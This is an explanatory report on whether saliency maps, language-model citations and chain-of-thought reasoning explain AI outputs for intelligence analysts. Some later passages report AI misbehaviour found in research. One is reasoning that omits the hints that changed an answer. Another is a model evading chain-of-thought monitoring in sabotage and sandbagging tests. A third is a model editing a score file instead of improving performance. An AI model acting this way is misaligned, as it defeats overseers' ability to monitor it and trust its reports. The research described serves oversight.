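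Later work has made these checks less decisive for choosing between methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed in tasks designed so that only one of several objects determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both checks to detectors, which an agency would need for the railway yard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparison with randomised networks for interpretability research generally, but calls correcting for the errors this exposes "a low bar". A map that fails can't help anyone debug the detector, but passing shows only that the map depends on the detector in some way, and the analyst still has to find out how.

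### When methods disagree

An analyst who doubts one explanation of a model's answer can compare it with another, but the two may disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree, for example about which features mattered most or whether a feature counted for or against the answer.

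The researchers then compared six methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP both ranked large patches and agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients worked with single pixels, as did SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and the two had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

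Two methods can also agree and both be wrong if they share a weakness. LIME and SHAP both cover up patches of the image, and Schlegel and Hänsch have shown how much the results depend on how this is done. They studied a network that maps floods in satellite radar images, using patches from 8 to 128 pixels wide and five ways of filling them. Different choices produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory explanation maps for the same image. One reason is that any filling adds something to the image. Water looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with the darkest value in the image removes what was there and adds something that resembles water. In the railway yard, a black patch might resemble a shadow.

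The same difficulty affects the faithfulness test that blanks out the highlighted pixels. When Schlegel and Hänsch used noise to do this, the network classified the altered areas as water, whatever had been there before. The choice of measure also matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes "comprehensiveness", the drop in the score when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency", the drop when only they remain. A launcher's shadow alone might keep the score high, yet removing it might make little difference because the tarpaulin also supports the score. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

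Changing the model can also change the explanation, even when the answer stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. The paper's main case study uses census records, so the figures may not apply to imagery. Still, an agency that updates its detector should be prepared for the heatmaps to change even when the bounding boxes don't.

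*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are closely correlated. For example, a longer vehicle casts a longer shadow, so one detector might rely on the vehicle's length and another, equally accurate, on the shadow's. A ranking that is true of one detector would then be false of the other. The computer check covers the logic of the proof, but not whether its assumptions fit a particular image detector.

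### What an attribution doesn't imply

Even if an agency avoids these problems by settling on one method, one background and one version of the detector, the analyst will still want to draw conclusions from the result, for example that the score would fall if the shapes were shorter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that she can't safely do so with a group of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The theorem applies to any method whose attributions always add up to the difference between the score and the average background score, and which treats a feature that doesn't interact with others as if it stood alone.

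Suppose, for simplicity, that a detector uses only one feature, the length of a shape. The attribution for length must then equal the detector's score minus the average background score. If the detector gives 0.6 at 18 metres and the background average is also 0.6, length receives zero. But the score could be flat, rising steeply or falling steeply around 18 metres, because the curve can bend elsewhere to keep the average at 0.6. Zero attribution therefore doesn't show that length is irrelevant, and by similar reasoning, a positive attribution doesn't show that a longer shape would score higher. For models flexible enough to bend like this, which include most neural networks, no test that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

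This theorem is a worst-case result, and real detectors might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict which way the output would move when a feature changed, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image experiments were a harsh test because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas an analyst would ask about a whole shadow or tarpaulin. The theorem also extends to groups of features, though.

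Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model repeatedly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change. For the railway yard, an analyst could shorten the shapes, erase their shadows or put them on snow, and record the score each time. This takes more work than a heatmap, and the altered photographs have to look realistic, but it answers the analyst's question.

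### Can a heatmap expose a mistake?

This might not matter to an analyst if odd-looking heatmaps revealed false detections. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested that idea on X-rays in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on images from one American hospital, then evaluated 303,768 decisions by each network at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Moving a classifier to a new hospital is like moving a detector from desert airfields to a snowy railway yard. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the check with random weights.

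The researchers tested whether heatmaps that concentrated more strongly on the chest accompanied correct findings, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the training hospital, the maps scored 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other. The networks' margins, meaning how far the output score lay above the reporting threshold, scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the maps to an error detector that already used these margins never improved its performance by more than 0.011.

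In Hanoi, one network's maps did carry some information. But at the training hospital, that network's more concentrated maps had been associated with slightly more errors, after allowing for confidence, so a rule fitted there made error detection in Hanoi worse. Keeping the half of the positive findings with the largest margins cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%.

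Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice something in a heatmap that it misses, but other results make this seem doubtful. On a benchmark set, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with the better network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. *Position* (2026), which argues that the stability of an explanation is a property of the model and method together, cites an earlier benchmark in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists.

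Chapagai and colleagues also point out that for one common network design, this kind of map is exactly the score spread over the image, so it can't serve as independent evidence for that score.

### Faults that show up across many images

Attribution has a better record when developers use it to study what a model has learned in general. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, examined eight networks that recognise military vehicles in a standard set of radar images. They divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the background, and used Shapley values to calculate each region's share of the attribution. The networks were 93% to 98% accurate on test images, yet the background received between 27% and 50% of the attribution. In the most accurate network, the background received 50% and the vehicle 27%.

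A network could score well partly by recognising the background, because the backgrounds differed slightly from one type of vehicle to another and the same differences occurred in the test images. Li and colleagues checked the Shapley values by varying the brightness of the background at random, which removed one of the clues, and the background's share fell. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) retrained six networks to ignore the background, and its share dropped from between 24% and 44% to below 10%.

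The exact percentages deserve little weight. Li and colleagues put the background's share at 34% in a network called MVGGNet, while *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) put it at 56% in the same type of network. The second paper divided the image into two regions instead of three, filled the gaps differently and used a different experimental set-up, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But both point to the same fault, and an agency could check for it before letting analysts use a detector.

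### The case for models that need no explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that much of this effort is misplaced and that people who make serious decisions should use inherently interpretable models, which a person can follow, such as a short list of rules. In her view, a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. A surrogate may also reproduce a model's answers using different features. She further objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image matters but not what the network does with it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

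Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than others, contrary to common belief. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data. She also describes a three-rule model, based on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which US courts use. COMPAS is a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs.

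The main reply is that deep neural networks often outperform simpler models, which Krishna and colleagues give as the reason for the interest in explaining finished models. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Another objection is that an explanation can be useful without fully reproducing the model. The Shapley values for the radar images were rough summaries, but they still led researchers to a real fault.

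Both sides may be right about different tools. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from structured data, in which each entry already means something to a person. A triage tool that ranks intercepts by sender, language and length uses such data. Before buying a black box for that job, an agency should probably have to show that a short list of rules does worse. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a detector has to turn pixels into something meaningful, and so far neural networks do this best.

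Partial solutions exist for imagery. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier designed for interpretation patch by patch, whose maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights. Rudin's objection still applies, because a patch shows where the classifier looked but not how it reached its answer. Rudin also mentions case-based reasoning, in which a detector might display the stored pictures of launchers and wagons that most resemble the shapes in the image. Alternatively, engineers could have one network measure length, width and axle spacing and let a simple rule decide, so that the analyst could check the measurements and see a wrong length if the network had found the wrong edges.

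Rudin draws her examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, not speech. A recording consists of thousands of pressure readings a second, and a heatmap over them would be of little use to most analysts. Case-based reasoning seems more promising. A classifier that names a speaker could play the analyst the stored recordings it rated closest, and she could listen for herself, though she still wouldn't know how it measured closeness.

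### What the analyst may conclude

Suppose the heatmap for the railway yard highlights the four shapes. If someone has tested the method on this version of the detector, the analyst can conclude that the score depended more on the shapes than on the ground, relative to the background that the software used. She cannot conclude that the shapes are launchers, or that wagons of the same length would have scored lower. She also cannot treat the map as corroboration, because it comes from the same photograph and network as the score. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

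If the heatmap highlights the tyre tracks instead, the X-ray results suggest that this one odd map is poor evidence that the detection is wrong. It is still a good reason for her to ask the detector's developers for two further checks. They can edit the tracks out of the photograph realistically and run the detector again. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, it depended on the tracks, and she knows this without having to trust any attribution method. They can also run the detector on pictures that show tracks but no launchers and count the false alarms.

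She could describe the result in her product as part of the methodology, for instance by writing that the detector's score fell sharply when developers removed the tracks. To support the judgement that launchers have arrived, she needs the intercepted call, the agents' reports, a second image and the detector's record on similar terrain.

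## Do a language model's citations and stated reasoning explain its output?

To judge whether launchers have arrived in the railway yard, the analyst needs evidence besides the detector's output, and she may ask a language model to find it in the reporting. Many such tools attach citations to their answers, and some also show reasoning the model wrote before answering. An analyst can read both without knowing technical explanation methods such as Shapley values. But the model generates the citations and reasoning as text, as it does the answer, so someone has to test whether they reflect how the model produced the answer.

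### From a question to a cited summary

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the best passages to the model along with the question. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set up a typical system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Their software cut Wikipedia into short chunks, found 30 for each question by matching keywords, reranked them with a second program and passed the top five to a model. The model predicted which chunks were relevant, chose which to cite and wrote an answer with citations. In some other designs, the software looks for supporting documents only after the model has written the answer, so the citations can't record where the answer came from.

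"Deep research" systems produce longer reports and divide the work among several components, each run by a language model. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual roles. A searcher condenses what the search engine returns, a researcher turns this into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. The paper compares the process to a game of telephone. Suppose an informant with second-hand access reports that launchers may reach the yard by Friday. The searcher might drop the "may", the researcher might merge the report with one about a different yard, and the orchestrator might attach the wrong citation to the result.

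Hirsch and colleagues compared sampled sentences with the input of the component that wrote them. They looked for invented claims, claims that relied on uncited input, dropped citations, and citations that covered only part of what a claim rested on. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of three open-source systems they tested, 3.8% of extracts copied from a single document had a problem. The rate was 62.0% for summaries that covered all the documents found in one search, and 70.8% for the researcher's notes. The orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, but 84.7% of the errors in finished reports started there, and about 30% of the errors that started there were invented claims. A language model judged the sentences, and its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences. The exact percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between copying from one document and merging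 several is too large to be explained by judging errors.

### How often do the citations hold up?

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a summary of reporting on the railway yard makes ten claims that need a citation and carries twelve citations. The cited reports fully support eight of the claims. One claim has no citation, and one cites a report that doesn't mention it. Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Nine of the twelve citations support their claims. The other three don't: one is the citation to the report that doesn't mention the claim, and two are attached to claims that other cited reports already support. Precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

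An agency needs to measure both recall and precision. A model that attached all forty reports to every sentence could have high recall, but its precision would be low and nobody would have time to check the citations. Precision alone would give a perfect score to a model that cited one claim correctly and left the rest uncited. Evaluators also apply different standards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research systems, gives an uncited factual claim zero recall but counts a citation as relevant even if it supports only some of the claim's key points. By that rule, a report of long shapes in the yard would count as a relevant citation for the claim that four launchers had arrived.

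Hirsch and colleagues tested three systems on only 20 research questions and found citation recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for the second system and 7.1% for the third. The third system ran on a much smaller model and tended to attach invented statistics to real sources. On 50 questions, AI-Q had 64.5% recall and 87.6% precision. Giving its orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes raised precision to 94.1% and recall to 69.7%, although the gain in recall could be due to chance.

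Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on the live web. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The last check resembles a strict form of precision. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
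| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reviewer would therefore learn very little from clicking a few links and seeing pages about the right subject. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 54.2%, did worse than Claude Opus 4.5.

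Two choices in the method probably lower the support scores. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the judge, again a language model, counted uncertain cases as failures. Neither choice easily explains why support fell when the researchers let two models make more searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. An analyst who asks for a more thorough search may therefore get a text that is less reliable even though it cites more sources.

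*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from another benchmark, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, an AI search service. All these tests used public material and models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A system that searches only an agency's own archive can ensure that every cited document exists, but it could still cite a real document that doesn't support the claim, which was the more common fault in Onweller and colleagues' results.

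The two measures also don't show what a summary left out. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that research agents found with those that experts had cited in surveys of the same topics. The best agent found 21% of the experts' papers, and the best of three newer agents found 25%. A summary could therefore support every sentence perfectly and still draw on only a quarter of the relevant reporting. The measures don't assess whether a source is reliable either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. Reliability may be the most important of these to check when the source is an informant with a motive to mislead.

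### A correct citation can be unfaithful

A model may cite a document that fully supports a claim without having taken the claim from it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training, and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalisation. The reader would see the same sentence and citation if the model had used the document.

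Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents without any surrounding facts, and asked the question again. Among cases where the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was random. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had earlier rated relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else.

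A matching phrase was therefore often enough for the model to cite a document. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but this figure comes from documents they altered to mislead the model, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The model could also have learned the answer from one document and cited another that contained the same words.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They found a value, typically a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory, because the passages no longer contained that value.

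The smallest model tested answered from memory in 1.2% of the decided cases and the largest in 13.3%. Both are Qwen models. A mid-sized Llama model had the highest rate, 15.7%. The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 17.6% when it was more than a century away. The four models that cited consistently still attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory. All six models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the models that agencies buy.

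Abbas and colleagues then ran an automatic checker of the kind developers use to test whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. They attribute this to the model's tendency to cite passages that agree with its answer. That would be a good explanation in ordinary use, where the passage does agree, but in the experiment the cited passages gave a different date and the checker missed the contradiction. An analyst who opened the passage would probably have noticed it.

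In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model produced a more helpful answer, which gave both the date in the passage and the date from the model's memory and included a warning that the source appeared to be wrong. A tool that did this reliably would show an analyst where the reporting and the model's memory conflict.

If a report supports a single claim, the analyst has her evidence, however the model arrived at the claim. This is less reassuring for a whole summary, because a model that starts from what it learned in training and then looks for reports that agree may leave out the ones that disagree. What it learned is also most likely to be wrong about things that have changed since training, and those changes are often what an intelligence service wants to know about. If a brigade moved last month, a model can still place it at its old base and cite plenty of older reports.

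### Does visible reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may not depend on these steps, just as it may not depend on a source the model cites. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) points out that, in legal reasoning, a model can name a real and accurate authority that has no effect on its verdict.

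Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. The hints included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so analysts shouldn't assume that a long, detailed argument is complete.

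Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

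These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure, probably because Young worded the hints more explicitly and counted acknowledgements more generously. A different method of classifying the same reasoning raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. An agency therefore can't treat a published rate as a measure of its own tool's faithfulness.

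The model's reasoning acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the expert's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%. Analysts could easily create a situation like the last one by accident. If an analyst includes her agency's previous assessment in the prompt, the model may argue for the same conclusion without mentioning the assessment. She might then treat the argument as independent support for that assessment.

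Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords related to the hints. These appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though there is little reason to mention a hint in a short answer to a multiple-choice question. Whatever the cause, an agency that stores only the final text loses most of this information.

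*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues differently for each. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

A model's stated reasoning can be worth reading even when it is incomplete. Young cites earlier researchers who argue that it may help people monitor a model even when it doesn't match the internal computation. If the chain of thought for the railway-yard summary includes a remark that a report was too old to use, the analyst can look at that report and decide for herself. But she can't conclude that her agency's previous assessment had no influence just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

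Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that an observer reading its chain of thought is less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

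OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. The tests involved sabotage and deliberate underperformance, so they don't show whether Astra leaves more out when it explains a summary of intelligence reports. They are still a reason for an agency to repeat any test of stated reasoning when it changes models, even if the new model gives better answers.

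The design of future models could make the problem worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

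### Reading the model's internal activity

OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Researchers have developed several that examine the numbers inside a network while it runs. One produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output. To draw it, researchers first train a "dictionary" that breaks the network's activity into features, ideally one per concept. They then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Such a graph might show whether a date in a summary came from a retrieved report or from the model's memory. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, notes that the dictionary is expensive to train and that someone has to work out what each feature means.

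The paper introduces a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, h, represents its state at one word or part of a word. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would affect the model's final layer, at that position and at later ones. This is the same kind of gradient as in a saliency map, except that they average it over a thousand texts. The result is one table of numbers, J, for each layer:

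J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

They can then read the state at any point in a new text:

lens(h) = softmax( W × norm(J × h) )

J converts the state into an estimate of its effect on the final layer, and norm rescales that estimate. W, a part of the model, turns the rescaled estimate into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The entries with the highest shares are words the model is disposed to use at some point, even if it never writes them.

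Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether these words play any part in the answer. The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the readout before the model answered "8", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". This is better evidence than a heatmap or a chain of thought, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed with it.

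The lens can also show things a reviewer would want to know. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's readout as the model typed the false values.

When the researchers removed the activity that the lens reads, the model could still extract facts from a passage about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared and its summaries became worse than those of a much smaller model. For summaries of reporting, the lens may therefore reveal little about which report a copied fact came from, and more about conclusions that a model draws from several reports together.

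The readout is also only a list of single words, so "launcher" and "wagon" could both appear in it without showing which explanation the model favoured. Some readouts make no sense even to the researchers. The researchers call the lens a useful addition to an auditor's tools but don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring, since well-practised behaviour may not rely on the activity it reads.

A reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so computing power isn't the main obstacle to routine use. An agency does need access to the model's internal numbers, which it has for an open-weight model on its own network but usually not for a model it reaches through a vendor's interface. Anthropic has released code and helped set up a demonstration for open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on one such model.

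Validating the lens for intelligence reports is further off. Anthropic's summary describes short prompts, staged scenarios and programming tasks, all on its own models. Before an agency could rely on the lens for a report, someone would have to run it on many cited reports with known errors and show that it finds errors a person reading the sources would miss. They would also have to count the false alarms, since a thousand-word report has more than a thousand token positions to read at every layer. Attribution graphs are even less practical for this because each one covers only one output in one context.

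### What an analyst can cite

Suppose the model's summary states that two informants saw launchers in the yard on Tuesday and cites a report for each. If the analyst reads both reports and they support the claim, she can cite them as reasons for her judgement, even if the model found them after writing the sentence. She still has to check whether both informants heard the story from the same person, which no citation measure covers. She can't count the summary as a third source, because it contains no observation of its own. If neither report mentions Tuesday, she has to remove the date unless she finds it in another source.

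Like the detector's error rate, the tool's citation recall on similar reporting belongs in her description of the methodology. Standard 206-01 already calls for performance metrics for public or commercial material. A recall of 80% would justify checking every claim that affects the judgement, because that figure doesn't show which two in ten are unsupported.

The analyst can use the model's stated reasoning as a draft argument. For example, the reasoning may be that launchers of this type travel with a command vehicle and that no report mentions one. If she confirms both points, she can make the argument in her own product and cite the reporting that supports it. She shouldn't write that the model reached its conclusion for that reason, because in the experiments with hints, the stated reasoning often omitted the hint that had changed the answer.

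A readout from inside the model can only help her decide what to check. If "fake" appeared while the model was processing one informant's report, she would have a reason to look at that informant's record again, but she couldn't cite the word as evidence that he had lied. Substitution tests also help her decide what to check. If the tool's developers change the dates in a set of old reports and the summaries still give the original dates, she knows the tool sometimes answers from memory, and she should read the most recent reports on the yard herself.

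## Do explanations improve analysts' judgements?

A faithful explanation may not help the analyst who reads it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people a task and advice from an AI, adding explanations for some participants, and comparing the results. On average, explanations have made little measurable difference to how well people and AI perform together. The exceptions suggest what a useful explanation would have to do.

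### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Studies of explanations measure different outcomes and sometimes treat them as the same. Questionnaires show whether users like or trust a tool. Users' decisions show whether they rely on the tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Comparing the final decisions with the correct answers shows whether they are more accurate.

Trust is a poor guide to the other two. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army's research laboratory, cites evidence that people's reported trust may respond differently to events than their actual reliance does. *AI and System Developers*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that users find saliency maps intuitive, but an analyst can find such a map easy to read and still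 accept a false detection.

Reliance and accuracy also do not always rise and fall together. In a hypothetical test, an analyst decides whether each of 100 images shows launchers or wagons. She sees the answer from a detector, which is correct on 80 of the images, and either accepts it or gives the other answer.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
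|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 14 | 78 |
| Explanation she can check | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises her accuracy from 72% to 78%, so it would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But her overreliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts, rises from 40% to 70%. She would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer. Only the explanation she can check makes her and the detector together more accurate than the detector alone.

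In general, if the detector is right with probability p, and she accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The persuasive explanation raises a by 0.15 and b by 0.30, so it improves accuracy only if p × 0.15 is greater than (1 − p) × 0.30, that is, if the detector is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the detector is right only half the time in snow, the explanation lowers her accuracy from 67.5% to 60%. An agency that tested the explanation on desert airfields would have recorded an improvement, because the detector is right more than two-thirds of the time there.

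### What explanations do on average

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues also noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. In that situation, anything that makes people accept more advice will improve their results.

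In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores.

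People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), although there were signs that journals had favoured studies with this result. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison, and neither did statements of its confidence.

The number of experiments makes the result for explanations look stronger than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results with and without explanations across very different experiments, so a benefit in one kind of task could disappear in the average. They suspect that some factors, such as the explanation and the type of AI, matter only in combination, but they had too few studies to test this. Still, an agency can't assume that a tool will improve analysts' decisions just because it comes with explanations.

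What mattered more was who was better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
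| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If this is right, an imagery analyst who has studied launchers for years could improve on the detector, while one who has just moved from another desk might make its results worse. An explanation wouldn't give the newcomer the knowledge she needs to judge it.

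Agencies may still have reason to keep the analyst where a tool scores higher. US rules make staff responsible for the analysis, so the comparison with people working alone is also relevant. Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. A false report of missile launchers could be such an error.

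The kind of task mattered too. Compared with the better of the two alone, combining people and AI lowered performance by 0.27 in tasks where people chose from fixed options and raised it by 0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results were of the second kind, and their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds was significant. This difference gives some support for using language models to help draft reports. But deciding whether the shapes are launchers is still a choice between options, even if a model writes the paragraph about them.

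### Automation bias in a military task

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as dangerous. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

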